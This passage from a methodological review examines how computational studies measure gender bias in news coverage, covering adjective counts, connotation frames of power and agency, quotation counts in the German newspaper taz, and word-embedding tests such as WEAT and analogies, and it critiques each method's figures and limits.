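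This result is weak evidence that *taz* describes men and women alike, because the ranking method could hardly have found a difference. For each actor, the pipeline selects the ten adjectives with the highest PMI in the sentences about that person. Actors average about six mentions, and six sentences may not contain many more than ten adjectives, so for most people the selection removes little. If the software then counts how often each adjective was selected across the year, as the "most frequent" heading suggests, the result is close to a list of the most common adjectives in the newspaper. That would explain why "last" and "German" rank highest for everyone.

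PMI also measured the association between an adjective and a single person, so it never compared women with men. An adjective such as "ehrgeizig" (ambitious) could have a count of 40 for men and 10 for women and stay off both lists, since the tenth adjective for women in the later version has a count of 71. The null result is decent evidence that *taz* uses the most common adjectives similarly for both genders, but it is little evidence about the rarer ones that carry stereotypes.

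The lowest-ranked words on the lists are also unstable. The later summary covers the same newspaper and year, but forms of "political" replace forms of "old" on the women's list. The two listed forms of "political" are still more common for men, at 3.0 per hundred men and 2.2 per hundred women. German adjective endings add to the difficulty because the software counts "junge" and "jungen" ("young") separately, so each form has to reach the top ten on its own. Reducing words to their dictionary form first would fix this.

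Counting a whole category of words avoids the top-ten problem. The later summary does this with German lists of feminine-coded and masculine-coded words, derived from Gaucher and colleagues' research on job advertisements. Feminine-coded words occur 11.9 times per hundred mentions of women and 10.8 times per hundred mentions of men, while masculine-coded words occur 8.1 times for women and 8.5 for men. Both gaps are small and in the stereotypical direction. Only the small size of the gaps is consistent with the first version. The rates in the later summary are at least four times those in the first version (about 2.5 and 1 per hundred), again for the same newspaper and year, and neither paper explains why.

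In *Gender Gap Statistics on Adjectival Usage in English*, students at the University of British Columbia took the adjectives that describe people in major news articles and labelled each one by hand as relating to power, appearance, behaviour, competence or emotionality. Men were often described with words for power and status, such as "strong" and "presidential". Grouping lets many rare adjectives add up to a usable count, but it can also combine different kinds of evidence. "Strong" is a judgement about a person, while "presidential" may only mean that the person was a presidential candidate.

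### Career and family words in news summaries

Dacon and Liu (2021), in *Does Gender Matter in the News?*, tested career and family words for gender bias in 296,965 short summaries of English-language news articles. The summaries came from two collections built by other researchers for news recommendation and classification. The Microsoft News collection covers six weeks in October and November 2019 and has 161,013 articles, 96,112 of them with summaries. The HuffPost collection has 200,853 summaries from 2012 to 2018.

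Dacon and Liu built two sets of words, which they describe as among the largest of their kind. One contains nouns that show a person's gender, along with gender-neutral nouns, and the other contains career and family words. They used the sets to sort the summaries into male and female ones and to measure what they call bias in distribution, content and wording.

1. **Distribution.** They compared how often men and women appear in each news category.
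2. **Content.** They compared the career and family words in summaries about men and summaries about women.
3. **Wording.** They scored the sentiment of each summary with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative values of the words and converts the total to a score from −1 to +1. They also used centering resonance analysis, which draws a network of the nouns that occur together and picks out the ones that connect the most others. They did this separately for male and female summaries and compared the 20 most central nouns.

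Dacon and Liu found bias on all three measurements, with men dominating the news, and concluded that women are "immensely marginalized". The corpora are large, and checking career and family words separately is the right test of the claim, because a newspaper could link men with careers without linking women with families. However, the conclusion is stronger than these methods support.

One reason is the text they used. Dacon and Liu point out that editors write summaries to attract readers, so a summary may emphasize a wedding or a scandal that takes up one paragraph of the article. HuffPost also supplies two thirds of the summaries, and the two collections cover different years, so a difference between them could come from the outlet or the date.

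Word lists also count words used in a sense the list was not meant to capture. "Home" in a sports summary usually means where a team plays, but it would count as a family word for the men in the team. "Family" has a similar problem in *Uncovering Gender Bias in Media Coverage of Politicians with Machine Learning*, where it is associated with Ireland's female ministers. It appears both in discussions of ministers' own families and in stories about social policy. The study examines ministers' husbands and wives using concordance lines, which show each occurrence of a word with the text around it. Reading a few hundred of these lines is a quick way to find out what a count contains.

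The sentiment score describes the whole summary, so a report of a woman's murder is negative however respectfully the journalist writes about her. If women appear more often in the news as victims, their summaries will score lower for that reason alone.

### Letting the words emerge from celebrity news

A word list can find only the themes its makers thought of. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, tested every word instead. They collected 15,917 articles (about 343,000 sentences) from the celebrity publications People, Us Weekly and E! News. They identified the person each article was about from its topic tags, and inferred that person's gender from the pronouns in the opening paragraphs of their Wikipedia page. This method was correct for all 80 tags they checked.

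An article counts as female if it tags at least one woman and no men, and as male if it tags at least one man and no women. Every word in the article counts as being about that gender. This context is very wide, but it suits articles about a single celebrity. The tagging rule also excludes any article that tags both members of a mixed-sex couple, so the study may understate how much of celebrity news is about relationships.

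Two thirds of the articles are about women, so Chang and McKeown removed articles about women at random until the two groups were equal. This discards about a third of the corpus but makes the counts directly comparable. They then calculated how each word's occurrences would divide between the groups if gender made no difference. A word that occurs 100 times should split close to 50 and 50, and a split of 80 to 20 would be very unlikely. The beta-binomial distribution they used also accounts for uncertainty in the word's true frequency, which matters most for rare words.

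Since they tested thousands of words, hundreds would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. More than 500 nouns, verbs and adjectives still passed. These are some of the nouns from the top 25 for each gender:

| Theme | With women | With men |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | gown, fashion, hair, look | |
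| Work | | movie, film, host, director |
| Family and relationships | husband, wedding, mom, pregnancy | wife, dad |
| Accusations | | assault, claim, misconduct |

The themes in the table are a rough sorting of their examples. Chang and McKeown used software to group the associated words by similarity of use and name each group. The "clothing" group had 25 words associated with women and none with men, while the "movie" group had 4 associated with women and 16 with men. When volunteers saw four words from one group and one that didn't belong, they picked out the odd word 53% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the words in a group do tend to belong together, though often not clearly.

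The results support the link between men and work, at least in the entertainment business. The clearest theme for women is appearance, as in the Google News study described earlier. Family words appear for both sexes. Most celebrities' spouses are of the opposite sex, so "husband" would be associated with women and "wife" with men even if journalists wrote about everyone's marriage equally often. "Wedding" and "pregnancy" are better evidence that coverage of women focuses more on family, though "pregnancy" is a weak test because it applies mainly to women. "President" is also among the top nouns for men, but in American celebrity news much of that may come from coverage of a single president.

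Chang and McKeown ran the same test on 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors, where family is rarely relevant. Women were associated with "respond", "email", "kind" and "caring", and men with "teach", "challenge", "brilliant" and "arrogant". These words fit the psychologists' division into communal and agentic traits more closely than any in the celebrity articles, so the stereotype that appears depends on what people are writing about.

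Some of these differences may come from who writes the articles. Zhang and Rayz (2021), in *Examining Stereotypes in News Articles*, studied 2.7 million articles published by 26 US publications between 2013 and early 2020, guessing each journalist's gender from the first name. They identified the articles' topics with topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same articles. Men wrote relatively more on international politics, crime and sport, and women on family, entertainment and music. There were many exceptions, and women wrote relatively more on US politics at 7 of the 17 outlets where that topic appeared.

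Zhang and Rayz did not look at the people in the articles. If female journalists also write about women more often than their male colleagues do, the difference in the topics they cover would be enough to put more family words near women, even if every journalist described men and women in the same way.

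## Measuring who acts, decides and is quoted

"She decided" and "It was decided for her" share a verb and a female pronoun, but the woman has the power only in the first. Counting the words that appear near mentions of women misses this difference because it ignores grammar. Researchers measure the difference either by rating what verbs imply about their subjects and objects or, more simply, by counting how often men and women are the subject of a verb.

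### Rating verbs for power and agency

A connotation frame is a set of ratings for what a verb implies about its subject and object. Rashkin, Singh and Choi introduced the idea in *Connotation Frames* (2015), where they rated verbs mainly for sentiment and tried the ratings on news media. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues added ratings for power and agency in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (2017). A verb's power rating shows which party has authority over the other, and its agency rating shows how active and decisive the subject seems.

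Three crowdworkers rated each verb. They saw it with placeholders, as in "X rescues Y", so that people's gender could not influence them. For power, they chose whether X has more authority, Y has more, or the two are about equal. The instructions gave an example of each: "X vetoes Y" for X, "X idolizes Y" for Y, and "X marries Y" for equal. For agency, they rated the subject as high, moderate or low. Someone who "determines" things, for example, seems more decisive than someone who "experiences" them. The ratings cover about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency.

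To score a person, an analyst turns the ratings into numbers. Under the rule that Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, used, a verb that favours its subject gives the subject +1 for power and the object −1. A verb that favours its object does the reverse, and an equal verb gives both 0. Agency works the same way but only the subject gets a score. Take an invented sentence:

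> Anna Roth implored the bank for a loan, overruled her deputy and vetoed the merger.

| Verb | Who has more power | Roth | The other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| implored | object | −1 | bank +1 |
| overruled | subject | +1 | deputy −1 |
| vetoed | subject | +1 | merger −1 |

Roth's total is +1 over three verbs, so her power score is 0.33. In a real corpus, the analyst averages over every verb attached to her in every article. *Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) is software that lets researchers run the whole procedure on their own texts.

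A program can score even this short sentence incorrectly. Parsers usually attach a shared subject to the first verb only, so a program that doesn't correct for this would credit Roth only with "implored" and give her a score of −1. "It was decided for her" would add nothing to the woman's score, because "her" follows a preposition and so is neither the subject nor the object.

The ratings are fairly noisy. Two raters gave the same answer 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency, though they rarely gave opposite answers. Some of the disagreement comes from rating verbs without context. "Deserves" reflects well on the subject in "The hero deserves appellation" but not in "The boy deserves punishment". *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) therefore collected ratings for 300 verbs in each of three languages, showing each verb in three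 full newspaper sentences. It argues that some disagreement is to be expected, and that very high agreement would suggest the task was too simple.

The ratings heavily favor the subject, which is a bigger problem for comparing men and women. Sap and colleagues' raters gave the subject more power for 72.8% of the verbs and the object more power for only 13.5%. Almost anyone who is usually the subject will therefore get a high power score, whatever the verbs are. If all verbs were equally common, the average subject would score about +0.6 and the average object −0.6. A difference in power scores between men and women may arise only because one group is the subject more often.

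Sap and colleagues applied the ratings to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, controlling for how much text each character had. Male characters were more often the subject of high-agency verbs and of verbs that give the subject power. Female characters were more often the subject of low-agency verbs, but were no more likely than male characters to be the subject of verbs that give power to the other party, such as "implore". The same gap in a newspaper would be harder to attribute to the writer, because journalists, unlike screenwriters, don't invent what people do.

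Mistakes about who is acting also tend to overstate people's agency. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) applies the agency ratings to text about LGBTQ people and checks a sample of paragraphs by hand. In several cases the method gave people high agency they did not have, but in none did it give them low agency when the text gave them high agency. In one case, the subject of "violate" was homosexual relationships, but the software credited the people with the action. Connotation frames remain in use despite these faults, most recently in *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which applies them to Wikipedia's accounts of wars.

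### Who had power in the #MeToo coverage

Field and colleagues adapted the method to news stories about the #MeToo movement, in which, from October 2017, women publicly accused prominent men of sexual harassment. They collected 27,602 articles that 1,576 outlets published between November 2017 and May 2018.

The existing ratings covered fewer than 30% of the verbs in these articles. The team trained a classifier on the rated verbs and used it to predict ratings for the rest, based on how each verb was used in its sentence. The classifier used embeddings from ELMo, a language model that produces a separate embedding for each occurrence of a word, so "push" gets different numbers in "She pushed him away" and in "push society to find the right words". The team also treated the subject of a passive verb as its object, so "She was overruled" lowers the woman's score.

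Among the 100 most frequent names, the highest power scores went to the #MeToo movement, Judge Steven O'Neill, the New York Times, Congress, Facebook, Twitter, Eric Schneiderman (the New York attorney general, who resigned after accusations of sexual misconduct) and Donald Trump. No woman was among them. The five lowest scores went to four women who had accused men and to the actor Kevin Spacey, who had been accused himself. Agency was more evenly spread between men and women, with Hillary Clinton and the actress Frances McDormand near the top. Women who had spoken in support of the accusers were portrayed most positively. Field and colleagues conclude that the articles "consistently present men as most powerful, even after sexual assault allegations".

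This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Most of the powerful names are institutions, and the three men include a president, a judge and a state's chief prosecutor, whose work is described with powerful verbs. The accusers' low scores also come partly from the method. A sentence reporting that a man assaulted a woman makes her the object of a verb that gives its subject more power, and a journalist can hardly report the accusation without such a sentence.

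Two of the team's narrower comparisons are better evidence that journalists have a choice in how they portray people. Rose McGowan, who accused Harvey Weinstein, scored higher on power than Leeann Tweeden, who accused Senator Al Franken. Articles about Tweeden mostly described what she said Franken had done to her, while articles about McGowan often reported her later statements, which made her the grammatical subject. For the comedian Aziz Ansari, the team compared 79 articles published before an accusation against him with 476 published afterwards. His power, agency and sentiment scores all fell. In the later articles, he and his accuser both scored lower on power than three journalists who had written about the case, so being a man did not guarantee him the highest power score.

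It is unclear how far to trust the scores. Two people read 30 articles mentioning Ansari and ranked 23 people and organisations by how powerful they seemed. The method picked the higher-ranked name in 35 of 49 pairs (71.4%). Counting mentions, or using the original ratings without the classifier, was right in fewer than 60%. The improvement of six or seven pairs is encouraging, but much of it could be luck. The software also missed most of the people. In the first ten articles, the team found 28 names that occurred at least three times, and the software found four.

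Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, tried to measure how people are portrayed without relying on verbs. They trained a model to predict human ratings of power, sentiment and agency for more than 20,000 words from the words' embeddings. They then gave the model the embedding of a person's name, averaged over the sentences where it occurred. This embedding reflects adjectives, job titles and anything else in the sentence, and the method needs no parser.

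Field and Tsvetkov's power scores for the people on Forbes magazine's list of the 20 most powerful people of 2016 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the magazine's order (1 would mean the same order). The three women on the list, Theresa May, Janet Yellen and Angela Merkel, scored lower than men with similar ranks. The gap disappeared when Field and Tsvetkov added the number of mentions to the score. They take this to mean that the press mentions these women often but describes them as less powerful than they are.

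Three women is a very small sample. The embedding of a name also reflects what the language model learned about that name in training. "King" may get a high power score because kings were powerful in the training text, even if the king in the article has just lost his throne. Field and Tsvetkov warn that other people with the women's first names could have affected the scores. On the Ansari articles, where the accusations had disrupted the usual power relations, their method did worse than counting mentions, so the verb method is the safer choice for such stories.

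They also scored the top tennis players of 2016. Men averaged 0.57 for power and women 0.52, but the difference disappeared when the score left out how often the press mentioned each player.

### Subjects, objects and quotations in *taz*

Grammatical roles can be counted without rating verbs. The pipeline in *Fair Play in the Newsroom* counts how often a person is the subject of a verb and how often the object, on the theory that subjects act and objects are acted upon. It also uses punctuation and verbs of saying to separate direct quotations ("'The branches will close,' Schmidt said") from indirect ones ("Schmidt said the branches would close"). The paper treats direct quotation as a mark of authority because it keeps the speaker's own words.

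These are the counts for 2023:

| *taz*, 2023 | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 35,595 | 56,044 | 38.8% |
| Subject roles | 18,625 | 30,303 | 38.1% |
| Object roles | 1,119 | 1,540 | 42.1% |
| Subject roles as a share of both roles | 94.3% | 95.2% | |
| Direct quotations | 6,501 | 10,588 | 38.0% |
| Indirect quotations | 2,529 | 4,215 | 37.5% |
| Direct quotations as a share of all quotations | 72.0% | 71.5% | |

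When a woman is either a subject or an object, she is the subject 94.3% of the time, against 95.2% for a man. This rate is a better measure of agency than women's shares of the two roles, which depend on how many men and women the newspaper mentions. Women hold 38.1% of the subject roles and 42.1% of the object roles. Object roles are so rare for both men and women that a difference of less than one point in the rate produces this four-point gap between the shares.

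If women were the object as rarely as men, they would have about 955 object roles instead of 1,119, a difference of 164 out of nearly 20,000 roles. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but parser errors on German pronouns could produce it. "Er" (he) can only be a subject, and its object form is "ihn". "Sie" (she) has the same form in both roles, so the parser has to work out its role from the rest of the sentence and will presumably make more mistakes.

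Direct quotations make up 72.0% of women's quotations and 71.5% of men's, a difference that could easily be chance. The count probably misses many indirect quotations, because German can report speech by changing the verb's form, without a verb such as "say". This would affect the comparison only if journalists used that construction more for one gender.

Being quoted directly may not be a sign of authority, either. Reporters often paraphrase a ministry's announcement but print a bystander's exact words because they are vivid. Other features of a quotation may matter as much. In a study of more than 370,000 Canadian news stories from the same year, the linguist Maite Taboada examined the sentence structure of quotations and the choice of reporting verb as well as the speaker's gender.

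The team interprets its finding for the whole period, that men are more often subjects and direct speakers, as a pattern of agency and authority. In 2023, at least, nearly all of the difference arises because men are mentioned more often. They have 61% of the mentions and 62% of the subject roles. Readers of *taz* do see more men acting than women, which may well matter, but relative to their mentions, women act and are quoted directly almost exactly as often as men. Earlier years could be different, and the same calculation on their counts would show whether they are.

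### Balancing the corpus by deleting articles

The team deleted articles to give others a fairer corpus for training language models. Their software first looks for articles that treat men and women differently, using four flags:

- **Sentiment:** the average sentiment towards men and women differs by more than 0.3.
- **Grammatical role:** the ratio of subject to object roles differs by more than 0.5.
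- **Quotation:** the balance of direct and indirect quotations differs by more than 0.5.
- **Naming:** the balance of names and pronouns differs by more than 0.5.

The software removes articles with at least two flags from the corpus, but users can change that number and the thresholds. It smooths the ratios so that a count of zero doesn't make a ratio infinite.

Single articles contain too little text for such ratios. In 2023 the average article had 1.6 people with a resolved pronoun, and the median article had two subject roles for men and none for women. A flag will often depend on one or two words, or on an article that has a man but no woman to compare him with.

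In the second step, the software deletes the articles that contribute most to the imbalance until the ratio of women to men is between 0.75 and 1.25 for both people and mentions.

The number of deleted articles differs between the two versions of the paper. In one, the flags remove 279,772 articles, about 15% of the corpus, and the second step removes another 17,815. In the other, the flags remove only 20, and the second step removes the roughly 17,800 men-only articles. If the same four flags can remove either 279,772 articles or 20, the result depends far more on how the team programmed them than on how *taz* writes.

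The team reports that the gap in subject roles fell from around 30 percentage points to roughly 5 after the deletions, and calls this one of the strongest improvements. The gap appears to be men's share of subject roles minus women's. In 2023 that difference was 24 points (61.9% against 38.1%).

Deleting 17,800 men-only articles cannot have reduced the gap in subject roles to 5 points. In the most recent years, both steps together removed fewer than 300 articles a year. The deleted articles contain an average of 10.7 mentions of men, so 300 of them contain about 3,200. Even if every one of those mentions were a subject role, men would still have about 27,100 subject roles in 2023 against women's 18,625, a gap of 18.5 points. With the usual share of mentions in subject position, the gap would be about 21 points. Reaching 5 points would require removing about 9,700 of men's subject roles, three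 times as many as the deleted articles could contain.

The result is similar for the whole corpus. To narrow the gap from 30 points to 5 by removing only men, the software would have to delete about 40% of men's subject roles. The deleted articles contain only about as many men as four years like 2023, out of 35 usable years, so the gap should have fallen to about 25 points at best.

The software's stopping rule supports the same conclusion. Its target ratio of 0.75 means three mentions of women for every four of men, a gap of 14 points. Since subject roles closely follow mentions, a corpus that only just met the target would also have a subject-role gap of about 14 points. The larger deletion of 279,772 articles could in principle have closed the gap, since it would remove roughly two in five of the articles in which the software finds anyone with a pronoun. But a deletion that large doesn't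 fit the annual totals of a few hundred. The before and after charts may instead show different calculations.

The second, smaller deletion also could not have changed how *taz* portrays women, because it removed no article that mentions a woman. Every sentence about women stayed in place, with the same verbs and quotations. Women's share of subject roles and direct quotations rises a little because the deletion removed some of the men.

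## Measuring career and family associations with word embeddings

Much of the evidence on career and family comes from word embeddings. They don't account for grammar, so they can't show who made a decision, but they have the advantage of drawing on every sentence in a corpus, including the many that mention neither a man nor a woman.

### How software learns the numbers

Researchers call a word's list of numbers its vector. Word2vec, the program behind the best-known news embedding, learns vectors by guessing missing words. It starts by giving every word random numbers, then works through the corpus one position at a time:

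1. It hides a word, such as "decision" in "The minister announced her decision on Monday".
2. It averages the vectors of the words on either side, and uses the average to guess the hidden word.
3. It adjusts all these vectors slightly, so that the right word would have scored higher.

After billions of small adjustments, words that could fill the same gap, such as "decision", "resignation" and "plan", have similar vectors. GloVe, the other common program, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and then fits vectors to the counts.

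Word embeddings can give a different result from a simple count of neighbouring words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when it is unusual. A count would therefore link nurses with men. In the embedding, "nurse" is closer to the words for women, because its position depends on all the contexts in which the word occurs.

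Google trained the best-known news embedding on about 100 billion words from Google News. It has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Google released the vectors but not the articles, so outside researchers can't look up the sentences behind a result.

The usual measure of how close two words are is cosine similarity. Multiply the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, do the same for every other position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

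> cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) combines these cosines into one score for a stereotype. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas such as "female" and "family".

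The career and family version uses four lists of eight words, all taken from an earlier psychological study. Two lists contain first names, including John, Paul and Jeff for men and Amy, Lisa and Donna for women. The career list includes "office", "salary" and "corporation", and the family list includes "home", "children" and "wedding".

Each name gets a score, s, which is positive if the name is closer to the career words and negative if it is closer to the family words:

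> s(name) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

The effect size, d, compares the two sets of names:

> d = [average s of male names − average s of female names] ÷ standard deviation of s over all names

This small example uses invented two-number vectors, with two names per gender and one word per theme. "Office" is (1, 0) and "home" is (0, 1). John's vector, (24, 7), has length √(24² + 7²) = 25, so its cosine with "office" is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

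| Name | Vector | Cosine with "office" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Paul | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Amy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lisa | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The men's scores average 0.24 and the women's −0.24, a gap of 0.48. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so the effect size d is 0.96.

A permutation test then asks how often a random split of the names would produce a bigger gap. Four names can form a first pair and a second pair in six ways. Putting John with Amy gives a gap of 0.88, which is bigger than the real one, and none of the other splits beats 0.48. The p-value is therefore 1 in 6, or 0.17, so the gap could easily be chance. Sixteen names can be split in 12,870 ways, which makes much smaller p-values possible. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, here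 the career and family lists, but its formula shuffles the names.)

The effect size d measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, but it is a poor guide to how strong the association is. If all four scores in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 0.96, because the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. The maximum value of d is 2.0, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same work. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, but in their experiments d has no such limit.

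A high d also doesn't mean that men's names are closer to career words than to family words. If John and Paul both scored −0.10 and Amy and Lisa both scored −0.50, every name would be closer to "home" than to "office", yet d would be 2.0, the maximum. The test combines four associations (men with career, men with family, women with career and women with family), and any of them could produce a high d.

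*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Scores also depend on how common the words are and on who chose the lists, and each of these problems needs its own check.

### What the analogies show

The best-known result from word embeddings trained on Google News uses analogies instead of WEAT. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word other than those three is "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They had thought that news might show little stereotyping, since many of its authors are professional journalists.

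To see how common such results were, they searched for pairs of words whose vectors differed in nearly the same direction as those of "she" and "he". Ten American crowdworkers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 pairs, such as queen and king, as appropriate and 29, such as nurse and surgeon, as reflecting a stereotype.

Only one of the 18 stereotyped pairs that the team prints as examples, "housewife" and "shopkeeper", clearly contrasts home with work. The others mostly contrast one job with another (interior designer and architect), one sport with another (volleyball and football), or one look or manner with another (petite and lanky, giggle and chuckle).

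The way software solves analogies also makes the results look worse than they are. The standard method excludes the words in the question from the possible answers because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix, the closest word to the result is often the one the solver started with. A solver completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" therefore can't return "doctor", even if that is the closest word. It has to pick another nearby word, and "nurse" is an obvious candidate. That answer is evidence that "nurse" is near "doctor" and perhaps a little towards the women's side, but not that the articles treat women as nurses instead of doctors.

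According to the appendix, the standard method also produces the opposite analogy in most of these cases. A solver that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse" may well complete "man is to nurse as woman is to" with "doctor". A single striking analogy is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

The search for pairs avoids the second problem but keeps a version of the first. A pair like "doctor and doctor" can never make the list, because two identical words have no difference and so no direction. The 150 pairs are the ones that differ most clearly by gender, so the 29 stereotyped ones are a share of that selection, not of all the words in the news. The search also needs a limit on how far apart the two words can be, because otherwise the best partner for nearly any word would be "her".

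A simpler measurement by the same team is more convincing. They placed 327 occupations on the line from "he" to "she", which doesn't require excluding any answers. The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher, with "boss" in twelfth place. The ranking correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and at 0.81 with the ranking from an embedding of general web text, so in this respect professional journalism is much like the rest of the web.

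### Career and family in Google News

Caliskan and colleagues ran their main tests on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated them on the Google News vectors. The table shows the three tests on gender, with the effect sizes psychologists had found in people.

| Test | People | Web text | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
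| Maths and arts, male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For career and family in Google News, the p-value was 0.0001 after rounding up, which corresponds to at most one of the 12,870 possible splits of the names. The male and female names therefore separate almost perfectly. This result is stronger evidence because other tests held up less well after the switch to Google News. The gap between names typical of white and black Americans fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and a test on young and old people's names found no association. Caliskan and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the smaller corpus, in which many names are rare.

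The figures can't show that newspapers are more stereotyped than the web, because both scores are close to the maximum and they come from different programs as well as different texts. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the scores shouldn't be compared with the 0.72 for people either, because the "subjects" in their tests are words.

It's also unclear what the names stand for. The vector for "Jeff" reflects all the Jeffs in the news, and if many of them are executives, it will be close to "corporation" however fairly journalists write about women in the same job. So WEAT scores reflect both who gets into the business pages and how journalists describe them, without separating the two.

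In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) report repeating the three tests on Google News. However, their p-values (0.001, 0.018 and 0.01) are the ones Caliskan and colleagues give for web text. For Google News, Caliskan and colleagues give 0.0001 and 0.027 for the first two tests. The repeat therefore adds little. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues' second analysis is more useful because it looks at career and family separately, which WEAT can't do.

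They selected the 5,000 nouns and adjectives that leaned most toward each gender, measured by how much closer a word was to the average of one gender's words than to the average of the other's. Software then grouped each set into 750 clusters of similar words and labelled the clusters by theme.

| Theme | Clusters leaning to women | Clusters leaning to men |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 38 | 19 |
| Career | 24 | 38 |

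Family clusters are twice as common among women's words as among men's, and career clusters are about 1.6 times as common among men's words as among women's. But nearly two in five career clusters lean toward women, and the two themes together make up only about 8% of each gender's clusters. The division is far less sharp than the WEAT score of 1.89 suggests.

The clusters also include words that are gendered by definition, such as "maternity" and "birthmother" among the women's family words, "paternity" among the men's, and "barmaid" among the women's career words. Some of the difference therefore reflects English vocabulary rather than journalists' choices.

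The team's later paper, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, refined the method to give common words more weight than rare ones. The gaps grew: women had about three times as many family clusters as men, and men had about twice as many career clusters as women. The category definitions may have contributed to these gaps. "Career" includes clusters about commerce and power, so it partly measures association with influence. "Family" includes any cluster labelled as being about kin or people. In the first analysis, "People: Female" was the fourth most common label among the women's clusters, so some of the extra family clusters may simply be words for women.

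WEAT tests only the stereotypes that someone has already written word lists for. Earlier researchers therefore missed the link between women and physical appearance in Google News, although it is stronger than any link they had tested.

Similar evidence comes from outside the United States. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders* trained embeddings on Kenya's *Daily Nation* and compared how closely women and men were associated with two long lists of words. Women were closer to domestic words, such as "housework", "kitchen" and "childcare", and men were closer to influence words, such as "powerful", "authoritative" and "dominant".

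The result was the same when the team replaced general words like "she" and "man" with the names of female and male politicians, but that version deserves less trust. The surname "ruto" is on both the female and the male list. The team also converted all the text to lower case, which turned the politician Charity Ngilu's first name into the ordinary word "charity" and the House, meaning Parliament, into "house", which is on the domestic list. The "house" error would probably move the domestic words closer to politicians, most of whom are men, so it can't explain why women were closer to those words.

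### Change over time

The Google News vectors give a single snapshot because Google pooled the articles before training. To track change over time, a researcher needs a separate embedding for each period. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the Google News vectors for the present, embeddings of the New York Times for each year from 1988 to 2005 as a check, and one embedding per decade of the twentieth century from Google Books and a historical collection of American English. Much of the paper compares the vectors with employment statistics, which is a separate question.

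Their best-known findings about adjectives come from the historical collection. These are some of the ten adjectives most associated with women in three of the decades:

| 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| charming | delicate | maternal |
| placid | sweet | caring |
| delicate | charming | emotional |
| dreamy | childish | protective |
| sentimental | colorless | attractive |

The gender associations of adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, which Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement. To test the method, they compared the scores for 230 adjectives with ratings that psychologists had collected from people in 1977 and 1990. The scores and ratings were clearly correlated in both periods.

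The lists suggest that one stereotype replaced another. The adjectives from early in the century describe a pleasant and rather helpless temperament, whereas the later "maternal", "caring" and "protective" fit the idea of women as carers. This agrees with the US opinion polls in which the belief that women are the more communal sex grew stronger. The lists are weak evidence about newspapers, however. Ferrer and colleagues describe the 1960s shift as a change in Google News, but the Google News vectors can't show change over time.

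In *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990*, Wevers (2019) trained four embeddings for each of six national newspapers, one per decade. He then measured whether the words for 25 themes were closer to male or female words and names, and whether this changed over time.

Most shifts were small across the six papers combined. The figures below are in standard deviations, apparently per decade, and a positive number means a shift towards women.

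| Theme | Shift |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.22 |
| Television | 0.22 |
| Job titles | 0.05 |
| Home | 0.00 |
| Words about work | −0.05 |
| Money | −0.24 |

Part of the reason is that the newspapers moved in different directions and cancelled one another out. In the liberal and conservative papers (*Telegraaf*, *NRC Handelsblad* and *Parool*), at least 80% of the shifts went towards men. In the Protestant *Trouw* and the social-democratic *Vrije Volk*, 72% went towards women. The Catholic *Volkskrant* was the most stable, with no clear change in 14 of the 25 themes, and 9 of the other 11 shifted towards women. Only money and sexuality moved the same way in every paper, money towards men and sexuality towards women.

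The shift in words for money fits the claim that news links men with economic power, and it happened while more Dutch women were taking paid jobs. Words for home did not shift. These figures probably can't show whether they were closer to women throughout.

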